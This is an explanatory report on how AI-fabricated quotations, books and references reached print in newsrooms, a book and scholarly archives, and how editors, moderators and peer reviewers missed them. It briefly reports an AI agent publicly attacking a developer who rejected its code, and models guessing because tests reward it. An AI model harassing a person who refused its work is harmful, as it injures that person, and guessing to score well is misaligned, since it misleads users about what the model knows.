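# How institutions detect and correct AI-fabricated content after publication

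## What counts as fabricated content and how publications correct themselves

Fabricated content is an invented quotation, person, work, reference or fact that a publication presents as real, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. In the spring of 2026 The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, as calling members of Parliament who had switched parties "turncoats". He had not used the word; a reporter had relied on an AI tool that turned a summary of his views into a quotation. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, more than two weeks after publishing it. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists this among some thirty cases since 2023 in which news organisations got into trouble over AI.

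Part of that list falls outside the definition. In August 2026 the Financial Times put a notice on a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because he had used AI to condense a longer draft, which the paper's code prohibits. The newspaper objected to how he wrote the column and did not allege that anything in it was false. The test here is whether the person, work or quotation is real, since AI can write a true article and people invented sources long before AI did.

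### Why language models invent details

A language model learns from a very large body of text which sequences of words are likely, and it writes by producing likely sequences. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three got the title and the year wrong. One answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and another "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", both believable titles for a computer scientist's thesis. A model can learn from other dissertations what a title usually looks like, but no pattern links a title to its author, so it needs that particular pairing in its training text to get the title right.

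Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the job of writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Take a mixture of half true statements and half plausible errors, and use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. If the classifier mislabels a share *e* of the mixture, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

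2*e* − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which ordinary training keeps small. Birthdays show how the bound bites. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and for people whose birthdays never appear in the training text the classifier does about as well as a coin toss. The bound then comes close to 1. A related result is easier to remember: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

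These bounds apply to the base model, before the further training that makes it an assistant, and they would not apply to a model that always answered "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute assistants' continued guessing to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing always has a better expected score than leaving a blank. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on concepts that do not exist, treats it as well established that models are more likely to make something up about a concept the rarer it is in the training data. This is a problem for publishing because writers often look for obscure details, such as a little-known study or a single remark from a speech.

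Access to sources reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. The tool in the Poilievre case seems to have had roughly accurate information about his views but still produced words he had not spoken. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and research agents, most of which could search the web, and found that 3–13% of the web addresses these systems cited had probably never existed. The researchers suspect, but could not confirm, that agents combine patterns from several pages into one new address.

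### Four kinds of fabrication

The easiest way to check a suspect item is to search for it in an index, archive or register. How much the search can show depends on what the model or the writer made up.

The clearest cases of fabricated content are works that do not exist, such as the imaginary books on a summer reading list that the Chicago Sun-Times printed in May 2025. In scholarship, the usual form is a citation to a work that nobody wrote. Many researchers call this a "hallucinated citation", but they do not all define the term the same way. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, counts a citation as hallucinated when no authoritative source matches all its essential details, including title, authors, venue and year. That definition would include a real paper listed under the wrong authors, which *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026)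 treats as a separate error. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, uses the most cautious rule, requiring both that repeated manual searches fail and that the reference contain demonstrably false details.

Finding a cited work in an index confirms that it exists, but failing to find it doesn't prove that it was invented, because the reference may be badly transcribed or the work may be missing from the index. Rao and colleagues faced the same difficulty with web addresses. They called a dead link hallucinated only if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it from any date, but this test would still count a real page as invented if the archive had never visited it.

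How to check whether a quotation is invented depends on where the words supposedly came from. In early 2026 the technology site Ars Technica attributed sentences to the software engineer Scott Shambaugh that he had not written. His actual words were in a public blog post, so anyone could have compared the two. If a quotation supposedly came from an interview, only the notes, a recording or the person can settle the question. An invented quotation that seems to give the gist can still misstate a person's position. The false Poilievre remark demanded that the defectors resign and fight by-elections, but the speech that the Times now quotes proposed a different policy, letting constituents petition to throw them out.

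Invented people are harder to detect. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, reported on "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, whom news outlets had quoted more than 30 times in recent months. A search for her practice found nothing, which is suggestive, but many real therapists have little presence online. A search for her name would have found Forbes and Glamour. Each article that quotes an invented expert makes the expert seem real to the next reporter. In professions that have a licensing register, checking it could settle whether the expert is real.

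Checking that a source exists does not help, and can even mislead, when the source is real but does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an AI agent that answered a biomedical question by reporting that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective, citing an identifier that leads to an eye study with no mention of vaccines. The figure was roughly right, but the agent had invented the connection between it and the paper. Jeong found that over 99% of the agents' citations led to a real paper, and that 15.9% of those papers did not support the claim, according to an AI judge (a second judge put it at 10.6%). A program that tests only whether references exist will pass all of these misused references, so a person or a more capable program has to read the cited papers to catch them.

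### Who checks what before publication

A checkpoint is any point, before or after publication, at which someone or something could check the content. Newspapers, syndicates, book publishers and journals each have several before publication, but most of these checks are meant to catch problems other than fabrication.

In *As copy desks vanish, 'the stakes are higher' for newsrooms*, Vento writes that a newspaper story traditionally goes from the reporter to a desk editor, then to a copy editor and back to the desk editor. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, 2018) describes each role. The reporter is responsible for the facts. The desk editor challenges doubtful claims and looks for gaps in the sourcing, but does not check the story line by line. The copy editor corrects style and grammar and may check names, figures and places against written sources, but does not usually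 call the people in the story. Under this division of labour, a copy editor would catch a misspelt "Poilievre" but would have no particular reason to look up his speech.

Magazines, and some digital outlets that run long features, add a fact-checker who took no part in the reporting and who compares every claim with the writer's source material. Nieman Storyboard (2025) describes the same split between the two trades. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), in newsrooms that have a checker, the checker proposes changes, the story editors decide on them, and the draft then goes to the lawyers and the copy desk. This check has a weakness, because it starts from material the writer supplies. In the 1990s, Stephen Glass of The New Republic got invented stories past fact-checkers by forging sources, including a website for a nonexistent company.

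Many outlets have fewer layers than this. In Borel's survey of outlets that cover science, 34% gave fact-checking to designated fact-checkers and 15% to copy editors, while the rest left it to reporters and editors. The New York Times abolished its copy desk in 2017, and The Texas Tribune laid off its own in 2023. The science writer George Johnson told Borel that a series of nets had "collapsed to one or two".

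A syndicate, such as King Features, which supplied the summer reading list, licenses the same content to many outlets. Editors at both the syndicate and the outlet can read the piece, but the outlet receives finished pages that none of its own reporters worked on, and each side can easily assume that the other has checked them. Borel found that around half of outlets did not fact-check aggregated content, which is drawn from other publications and is similar to syndicated content but not the same.

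Book publishers edit manuscripts heavily, but few pay for fact-checking, which leaves it to the author. An editor works on argument and structure, a copy editor on language and consistency, and a proofreader on the typeset pages. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and still reached print with 26 unsound quotations.

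The submission check at a scientific journal mostly establishes whether the manuscript is complete, and the January 2026 recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors present the presubmission checklist in those terms (ICMJE, 2026). An editor then judges whether the paper suits the journal and merits review, and peer reviewers assess its methods and conclusions. Production covers copy-editing, layout and proofs. None of these steps is mainly meant to confirm that every reference exists. The committee's 2025 update added guidance on authors' responsibility for the accuracy of their references (ICMJE, 2025). *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (Schneider, Woods and colleagues, 2021) observed that most publishers did not systematically check the bibliographies of submitted manuscripts. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026)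 found invented references in nearly 300 published papers from the main computational linguistics conferences.

### The remedies and who issues them

Newspapers and journals share much of the vocabulary of correction and mean different things by it.

A correction, which journals also call an erratum, is a published notice in which a publication names an error and gives the right version. According to Brookings' *Corrections* (1998), American journalists correct errors of fact and leave errors of emphasis or analysis to the letters page. An invented quotation is an error of fact, so this convention allows a correction, but habit may still keep reporters from seeking one. Geneva Overholser, then the Washington Post's ombudsman, described reporters who had learned not to raise a mistake with their editors unless someone complained. For medical journals, ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*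 asks for a notice that details the changes and cites the original. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, is more restrictive. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarizes COPE's guidance as reserving corrections for small errors that leave the conclusions standing and involve no misconduct.

An editor's note is less strictly defined. Editors use it to explain how an article came about or what went wrong with it, and it may accompany a correction, stand alone or replace the text. The Times used one to explain the Poilievre quotation, telling readers that the reporter should have checked what the AI tool returned. When the Mississippi Free Press discovered that one of its columnists was not who they claimed to be, it kept the page online and replaced the column with a note.

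NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) defines an expression of concern as a notice, typically from an editor, that draws attention to possible problems in a publication. The Council of Science Editors adds that the notice does not correct or retract the article. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE's 2025 guidance recommends one when concerns are credible but there is too little information for a decision, or when resolving them will take several months. The notice can be followed by a correction, a retraction or no change, and it can also stay in place permanently.

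A retraction withdraws a whole article while leaving a record that it existed. The journal publishes a separate retraction notice. It may retract an article because of misconduct or honest error, if readers can no longer rely on it. COPE's 2025 guidelines list fictitious authorship, unverifiable authorship and undisclosed involvement of AI among the grounds for retraction. A fictitious author is therefore reason enough to retract a paper, whatever its quality.

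Removal means taking an article offline, with or without a notice. For journals it is an exceptional step, which NISO reserves for cases such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy or health. NISO also expects the publisher to preserve the article's metadata, such as its title, authors and date. News sites remove articles much more readily and have no equivalent duty to keep a record. Business Insider took down 38 essays in 2025 over doubts about who had written them. Publications also use the terms inconsistently. The architecture magazine Dwell told its readers that it had "retracted" an article by a suspect freelancer when it had actually removed it.

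## How AI-fabricated passages got past newsroom and book editors

In four cases from 2025 and 2026, the fabricated text can be traced from one person to the next because the writers later described what they had done. Their editors have said much less. The accounts therefore cover in detail how each mistake began, but often include little about what happened to it afterwards.

### The "Heat Index" summer guide

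The Philadelphia Inquirer published "Heat Index", a summer guide of more than 50 pages, on 15 May 2025, and the Chicago Sun-Times published it three days later. One article in the guide recommended 15 books. NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025) reports that only five of them exist, among them Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*. The other ten had invented titles and descriptions but were attributed to real novelists. The list credited Isabel Allende with a new saga about a coastal town and rising seas. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025) quotes the entry for Andy Weir, which describes a thriller about a programmer who discovers that an AI system has become conscious, a plausible plot for the author of *The Martian*.

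Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, used AI to help research the list and did not check the results. He told 404 Media that the mistake was so obvious he could not believe he had missed it. He was also producing a lot of copy. In an interview excerpted in *The Atlantic takes a look at the Sun-Times AI fiasco* (Miller, 2025), he said that publishers who want this much content "know that I can't write 48 stories".

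Buscaglia supplied the guide to the syndicate King Features, which belongs to the magazine company Hearst. King Features says it strictly forbids AI-written material and that Buscaglia did not disclose his use of it. It is unknown whether anyone there read the list critically. Bauder (2025), reporting for the Associated Press in *Fictional fiction*, could not establish who at the syndicate was responsible for editing Buscaglia's work.

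Victor Lim, a vice president at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody at the company had reviewed the guide, and that historically nobody there had reviewed the inserts it bought from King Features. Because the inserts came from a newspaper publisher, he said, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". Lisa Hughes, the Inquirer's publisher, told Bauder that her newsroom had no part in producing syndicated features. Her statement gives no sign that anyone at the Inquirer read the pages before they went to press, though it does not rule that out.

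The Inquirer had bought comics, puzzles and other material from King Features for more than 40 years. Printing such material unread is reasonable, since a comic strip contains hardly any claims that could be false. The newspaper seems to have treated the reading list the same way, although each entry contained at least one factual claim, that the book existed. Nobody who handled the list after the AI tool generated it is known to have looked up any of the titles before it was printed.

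### Ars Technica's article about Scott Shambaugh

Ars Technica had a written policy on AI and produced its article about Scott Shambaugh in-house. Shambaugh had blogged about an AI agent that attacked him online after he rejected its code. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, shared the byline with Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, and a draft existed by Thursday 12 February 2026.

In a later statement, reproduced in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, Edwards said he was working from bed the next day with COVID and a fever, adding material from a new post on Shambaugh's blog. He tried to extract exact quotes with an experimental tool built on the coding assistant Claude Code, but the tool refused to process the post, apparently because it described harassment. Edwards pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with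 a paraphrase that he took for Shambaugh's own words. He put the paraphrase in his outline notes and then in the article without checking it against the blog.

Shambaugh had guessed at a different cause. His site blocks AI tools from reading it, so in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* he supposed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and had made up quotations instead. By Edwards's account, the chatbot had the full text of the post. Edwards's version is more worrying for an editor, since a reporter who has given the tool the real source has some reason to feel safe.

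Orland did not check the quotations either. He "trusted me to provide accurate quotes", Edwards wrote. The blog post was a couple of pages of plain English, so checking the quotations against it would have taken minutes. Nobody from Ars Technica contacted Shambaugh, who could have said at once whether the quotations were his. In his statement, Edwards mentions his boss only as the person he asked to take the article down, and he does not say what an editor did with the draft before publication. According to the retraction notice in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026), the article went up at 2:40 PM and came down at 4:22 PM.

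Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) attributes the error to a failure to follow the site's rules. The site bans AI-generated material unless it is labeled and presented as a demonstration, and Ken Fisher, the editor in chief, wrote that this rule "is not optional". But the rule could work only if the writer knew the text was AI-generated. Edwards thought the words were a source's, so he saw nothing to label. Orland, who knew even less than Edwards, said in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that he follows the rule "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published".

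Ars Technica treated the failure as an individual one. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the reporter, Edwards, lost his job within weeks. The site also promised readers a guide to how it does and does not use AI.

### Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch edited De Standaard in Brussels and NRC in Amsterdam, then ran the Irish arm of Mediahuis, which owns NRC. In October 2025 he became the group's "Journalism and Society" fellow, with a brief that included the responsible use of AI in newsrooms, and he began a Substack newsletter. NRC investigated him in March 2026. It found that 15 of 53 posts contained dozens of quotations that do not appear in the articles and studies he cited, according to Fintan O'Toole's *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (The Irish Times, 2026). Seven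 of the people he quoted confirmed that they had not said the words.

In Press and Democracy's *I am admitting my mistake*, he explains that he summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook tool and wrote from the summaries, "trusting they were accurate". He says he put words into people's mouths where he should have paraphrased them. Emily Bell, a journalism professor at Columbia University and one of the people he misquoted, finds this account too generous. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), she writes that he attributed remarks to eight people from the magazine's "Journalism 2050" issue, but that none of them appeared in the project. If she is right, he had no remarks of theirs from the issue to paraphrase.

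The difference affects how much blame Vandermeersch deserves. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) treats turning a summary into direct speech as a breach of journalistic standards in addition to the failure to verify. An editor who had only the finished article could not have told the difference.

Substack has no newsroom between writer and reader, and Vandermeersch presumably managed the newsletter himself. Some posts later ran as articles in the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph, which have editors. Mediahuis's guidelines require direct quotations to reproduce the words a person spoke. Gert Ysebaert, its chief executive, said in a statement in The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI* that the group's strict rules call for human oversight and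 that Vandermeersch's work had not met them.

There is no public record of what the Irish editors checked. A few months earlier they had reported to Vandermeersch as their chief executive, and his standing may have taken the place of checking. The evidence does not establish this, since the papers might have treated an unknown contributor's column the same way. His reputation as the person in the group who warned others about AI probably did matter. He had told colleagues to beware of invented quotations and had written about made-up experts in the British press, so an editor worried about AI would have had little reason to check his work first.

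The arrangement also depended on Vandermeersch to report his own errors. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* that Vandermeersch learned in 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations and did not correct them. The Irish Times argues that he had a clear obligation to tell the newspapers that had reprinted his work, but he took no action until NRC published its findings.

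### *The Future of Truth*

Of the four texts, Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth went through by far the most editing. An imprint of BenBella Books published it on 12 May 2026, with more than 400 citations and a foreword by the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Rosenbaum says editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations in five rounds over 15 months. In *Steven Rosenbaum*, Harbinger (2026) reports that about 30 people worked on the book and that it contained about 20 fabricated quotations. Rosenbaum counts 26 faulty quotations, which may include genuine ones attributed to the wrong source.

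Five days after publication Ben Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, asked Rosenbaum about a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Did he have a citation? Two days later the story was on the newspaper's front page. The examples in The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI* differ in ways that matter for anyone trying to catch them:

- The technology journalist Kara Swisher never said the words that the book attributes to her, which compare a language model to a mirror.
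- Two remarks that Rosenbaum credits to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett are not in it, and she says they are also wrong.
- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, did say what the book quotes her as saying, but in a 2023 radio interview and not in her book *Artificial Unintelligence*, which Rosenbaum cites.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first half of his quotation and not the second.

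A web search for Broussard's sentence might well have turned up the interview and reassured the editor. Asking whether the McIntyre passage sounded like him would also have reassured the editor, since McIntyre said the ideas agreed with his work. For Barrett and Broussard, the reliable check was to open the cited book and look for the words.

Rosenbaum says the AI tools' mistakes were easy to spot at first: web addresses that led nowhere, false DOIs (the permanent identifiers of scholarly works) and quotations with no source. He and his editors removed those, but errors that read cleanly stayed in. He adds that AI "fixed" some quotations during the editing. If so, an editor could have approved an accurate quotation that AI then made wrong before the book went to print, and would have had no reason to check it again.

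BenBella did not respond to The New York Times, so we can only infer why nobody checked every quotation. Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026) suggests that verifying everything would have taken about as long as doing the research from scratch, which would have removed the reason to use AI. This is plausible for a book with 400 citations, though finding a passage in a source is usually quicker than finding the source. It does not explain the lapse at Ars Technica, where the whole source was one blog post.

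### Why editors saw nothing to query

Editors query what looks wrong, such as a sentence that does not parse, a figure that contradicts an earlier one, or an accusation that could bring a lawsuit. The fabricated passages in these cases had none of those features. The invented novels were the kind their supposed authors write, and the invented quotations were bland remarks about technology, emotion and the future of journalism. Swisher and Bell could both tell that something was off, and Bell told NRC that her invented quotation "makes me sound like an idiot". But an editor who had never met Bell would have seen a media commentator talking as many do. The Irish Times observes that inane corporate phrasing was common among media executives long before AI.

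Language models generate likely text, so their fabrications tend to resemble real passages. This resemblance removes the cue that would prompt an editor to check the source. Rosenbaum's editors made the problem harder to see by removing the clumsy fabrications, because the remaining ones looked like the rest of the manuscript.

Everyone also had a reason to think that someone earlier had checked that the material was real. Chicago Public Media relied on King Features, which seems to have relied on Buscaglia to obey its ban. Orland relied on Edwards, and the writers relied on their tools. In each chain the writer was best placed to compare the text with its source, and when the writer didn't, later readers received a version that already looked finished. The rules at King Features, Ars Technica and Mediahuis did not change this, because they set requirements for writers but gave editors no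 way to notice when a writer broke them. Rosenbaum even disclosed in his acknowledgments that he had used ChatGPT and Claude, but that did not lead anyone to check every quotation.

This is why adding more rounds of the same kind of editing may achieve little. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a manuscript contains 40 invented quotations and that each editorial round has a pass-through rate of 50%, meaning that it lets through half of the fabricated items that reach it. If the rounds are independent of each other, five of them leave

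40 × 0.5⁵ = 1.25

quotations, or about one. Now suppose that 20 of the 40 are clumsy and 20 read cleanly, and that every editor catches all of the clumsy ones and none of the others. The first round still removes half. The next four remove nothing, and 20 invented quotations reach print. Rosenbaum's description is much closer to the second case than to the first.

The share of AI-fabricated passages that get past editors is unknown. Rosenbaum has a count of the quotations that got through, but not of the fabrications that he and his editors removed. The four cases have a similar problem as a group, since an invented quotation that an editor deletes before publication rarely makes the news. They are good evidence of how checking breaks down, but a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

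### Are staff cuts to blame?

Many journalists would blame these failures on staff cuts, which have cost newsrooms the people who used to read everything twice. The "Heat Index" affair seems to fit that explanation. Axios (2025) reports that the Sun-Times had recently cut its editorial staff by 20%, and NPR notes that the buyouts came two months before the guide appeared. The critic Gabino Iglesias told NPR that very few full-time book reviewers remain in the United States. A reviewer would probably have noticed that the guide included a new Allende novel no publisher had announced.

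However, Lim said that the company had historically not reviewed King Features inserts, so on his account the buyouts did not remove a check on this one. Cuts may still have affected how the list was produced. A newspaper with fewer writers has more reason to buy finished pages, and a syndicate under pressure on price has more reason to ask one freelancer for a very large number of stories. Buscaglia's remark about the 48 stories supports this explanation. Staffing therefore helps explain why the list was so badly made, but it reached subscribers because the company had long printed inserts without reviewing them.

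Many newspapers were already publishing some online stories without copy-editing them by 2009. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, describes in Nieman Reports a survey of 155 US newspapers that his colleague John Russial published that year. Only half of the newsrooms always copy-edited the stories they posted online, and a quarter of papers with a circulation above 100,000 never did. Only a third of the editors said they copy-edited blogs. In print, newspapers traditionally edited every story, including staff columns and guest opinion pieces, for accuracy, style, taste and libel.

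More than a decade before ChatGPT, newspapers, including larger ones, were already deciding that some kinds of text did not need a second reader. Russial's figures record only whether a copy editor saw a story, which is weak evidence that anyone checked its quotations.

There does not seem to be a current version of the survey. Recent evidence consists of reports from single newsrooms, such as the Sun-Times, and studies of particular fields, such as Borel's 2018 survey of outlets that cover science. Without an industry-wide figure, nobody can say whether the share of unedited copy has risen since 2009, or whether fabrications turn up more often where there are fewer editors.

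The individual cases only modestly support the staffing explanation. About 30 people worked on Rosenbaum's book. At Ars Technica, two experienced journalists shared a byline, and the pressure Edwards described came from illness and a rush to finish. Someone to take over for the day would have helped him, which is partly a staffing problem, but he says he should have taken sick leave. O'Toole suspects that Vandermeersch's years as a newspaper executive led him to look for savings. Vandermeersch says he was enthusiastic about the tools and wanted to experiment, and because he was writing his own newsletter, there was no obvious salary to save.

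More editors would have helped if someone had told them to look for the source of each quotation, but no one seems to have done so, in the well-staffed cases or the others. Maier cites research in which error rates fell markedly when reporters rechecked their work sentence by sentence. Buscaglia, Edwards and Vandermeersch all say they skipped that step.

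## How invented references get past preprint moderation and peer review

Invented references are easier to count than invented quotations because a program can read a paper's reference list and check it against public indexes, which cover most scholarly works. Newspapers have no comparable index of what people have said.

Many scientists post a preprint, a version of the paper made public before peer review, and anyone can compare its reference list with the one in the journal version. One preprint server, arXiv, has also let researchers study the submissions it rejected. They can use these records to estimate the share of invented references that get past moderation or peer review, which nobody has been able to do for newsrooms or book publishers.

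### Counting references that no index can match

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 onwards. The papers came from four archives. Three hold mainly preprints: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, is a US government library of biomedical journal articles, from which the team drew a random 10%, excluding preprints.

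Their program searched for the title of each reference in a combined copy of two open indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It tolerated small differences, such as up to three wrong characters or a missing subtitle, and matched 95.1% of references. Among the rest, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, set aside news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and re-extracted titles that earlier software had garbled. After a second search, 1.54% of references still had no match.

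The last step was a Google Scholar search. Google Scholar covers more than the open indexes but sometimes lists a work only because another paper cites it, so an invented reference could have an entry there. The team therefore accepted a work listed only through citations if at least three works cited it or mentioned its title, according to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*.

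An unmatched reference may still be a real work, and even a nonexistent one need not come from a chatbot. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, found that articles dated 2019 and 2021 had cited a paper that was never written.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the change in the unmatched rate instead of the rate itself. The rate was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they took that month as their baseline and fitted the model

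*U* = α + ε<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub> + η

Here *U* is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched, α is a constant, and η is random error. The term γ<sub>j</sub> accounts for works from some journals always being harder to find than works from others. The term ε<sub>t</sub> is the rise in the unmatched rate between November 2022 and month *t*. Multiplying ε<sub>t</sub> by the number of references in that month gives the estimated number of invented references.

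If 3 references in 1,000 had no match before ChatGPT and 7 in 1,000 have none now, the method attributes the extra 4 to language models. It cannot identify which 4 of the 7 those are, so it produces an estimate for the whole archive but not a list of the offending papers.

The results for August 2025, the last month with data, were as follows.

| Archive | References checked | Estimated share invented | Estimated number that month |
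|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four archives for 2025. That total includes a projection for September to December, which extends an exponential curve, and it depends heavily on PubMed Central, which supplies nearly two thirds of the August figure. The 10% sample contains fewer than 300,000 references in an average month, so the figure of 8,140 invented references must have been scaled up to the whole collection.

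The team calls its estimate conservative, and its matching rules do tend to undercount invented references. A real title listed under invented authors counts as a match, and the 18.2% of references that gave no title were excluded. However, the estimate could be too high for 2025 papers, because indexes take time to list new works and references to other 2025 papers may be harder to match than older references were. A manual check is the best evidence that this did not distort the result much. Eight students searched for 100 unmatched references from each of the four archives, without using language models, and the share they judged invented agreed with the estimate for every archive. With samples of 100, agreement means only that the two figures were within about ten percentage points of each other.

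### Many papers with a few invented references each

Zhao and colleagues' data suggest that most invented references are spread across many papers, rather than concentrated in a few that a chatbot wrote from start to finish. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The corresponding rises on PubMed Central were 1.4 and 0.02 points. SSRN is a partial exception, because its share of heavily affected papers rose by 2 points.

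Invented references most likely appear because authors ask a language model for relevant literature, receive a mix of real and invented works, and add some without looking each one up. In laboratory tests from 2023 to 2025, 19.9% to 91.4% of the references that models produced were invented. The rates in the archives are much lower, presumably because most references do not come from a model and authors remove some of those that do.

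Invented references are more common in the social sciences and computer science, in papers by one author or a small team, and in papers whose last-named author had published little before 2023. On arXiv, last-named authors on papers with unmatched references had 62% fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers without them. Subfields whose abstracts looked more AI-written also tended to have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). This supports the idea that language models are the cause, but the correlation is across subfields rather than individual papers, and it depends on software that guesses whether a machine wrote a text.

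Zhao and colleagues also found that many authors named in invented references cannot be traced. Those who can be traced have published 68.8% more papers than authors named in comparable real references. This may help explain why reviewers miss invented references, since a well-known name beside a plausible title gives them little reason to check further.

### What arXiv's moderators stop

arXiv does not peer-review papers. Its moderators decide whether a submission is suitable, often from the title and abstract alone, and software flags some manuscripts for a closer look because of features such as an unusual bibliography. Nobody systematically checks the references.

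Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected since January 2022. In August 2025, the rate of invented references in rejected manuscripts was 2.2%, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of all invented references were in manuscripts that moderators accepted.

The two figures are compatible because arXiv rejects a small share of submissions. If the ratio of 4.5 is typical, rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all submitted references but about 21% of the invented ones. Moderation therefore removes invented references more often than it would by chance, probably because they tend to appear in manuscripts that moderators reject for other weaknesses.

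The 78.8% is a fair measure of how much gets through when nobody is looking for invented references. It does not show what moderators would catch if they looked, and it predates a change of policy. The Decoder reports that arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban for leaving unchecked AI output, including invented sources, in a manuscript. The threat could reduce the number of invented references submitted even if moderators catch no more of them than before.

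### What peer reviewers stop

To test whether journals catch invented references, Zhao and colleagues began with 9,245 bioRxiv preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, journals or conferences had published 3,992 of them, and 2,241 of those were available in PubMed Central for comparison. The researchers estimate that 85.3% of the invented references in the preprints remained in the published versions.

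This is the most direct evidence available on peer review, but it has several limits. The team could follow only about a quarter of the preprints. The rest include any paper that a journal rejected because of its references and that never appeared elsewhere, so peer review as a whole may stop more than 14.7%. But the figure could be too high, because the team compared titles to decide whether a reference had survived, and an invented title that a copy editor reworded might count as removed. It also excludes invented references that authors added during revision, perhaps to satisfy a reviewer who wanted more literature.

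The 14.7% figure also combines the work of everyone involved between preprint and publication, including the authors. When a reference disappeared, an author may have noticed the mistake or simply cut the paragraph. The reviewers' own contribution could be smaller, and it can't be separated out.

The 78.8% figure is for arXiv and the 85.3% figure is for bioRxiv, which have different authors and different screening. Their product, about two thirds, is therefore not the share of invented references that survive both checkpoints in any real group of papers.

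Publication in a good journal is only a modest safeguard against invented references. Zhao and colleagues ranked the journals in PubMed Central by how often their papers become highly cited. The top tenth clearly had the lowest rate of invented references, and the bottom tenth had the highest. In the tenths between, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

Invented references also get past peer review at computer science conferences, where review is fast and reviewers are overloaded. Sakai and colleagues took all 17,842 papers from six computational linguistics conferences held in 2024 and 2025 and extracted about 740,000 references. Their program searched for references that named arXiv or one of the field's main venues and flagged those whose titles it could not match. The three researchers checked the flagged references by hand. They found an invented reference in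 20 papers (0.28%) in 2024 and 275 papers (2.59%) in 2025. The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the last of the six conferences. Of the 154 affected papers there, 105 were in the main conference or its companion volume, both of which select papers competitively.

These totals are minimums, because the program did not check references to books or to journals in other fields. An unmatched reference is also not necessarily invented. In the hand check, just 5.5% of papers with one flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more.

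Sakai and colleagues also looked at manuscripts under review, which authors can choose to make public. Flagged references were somewhat more common in these manuscripts than in accepted papers, so peer review seems to filter out a few of the affected papers. The evidence is weak because only about a fifth of authors make their submissions public, most flagged references are false alarms, and reviewers may have rejected the papers for other reasons.

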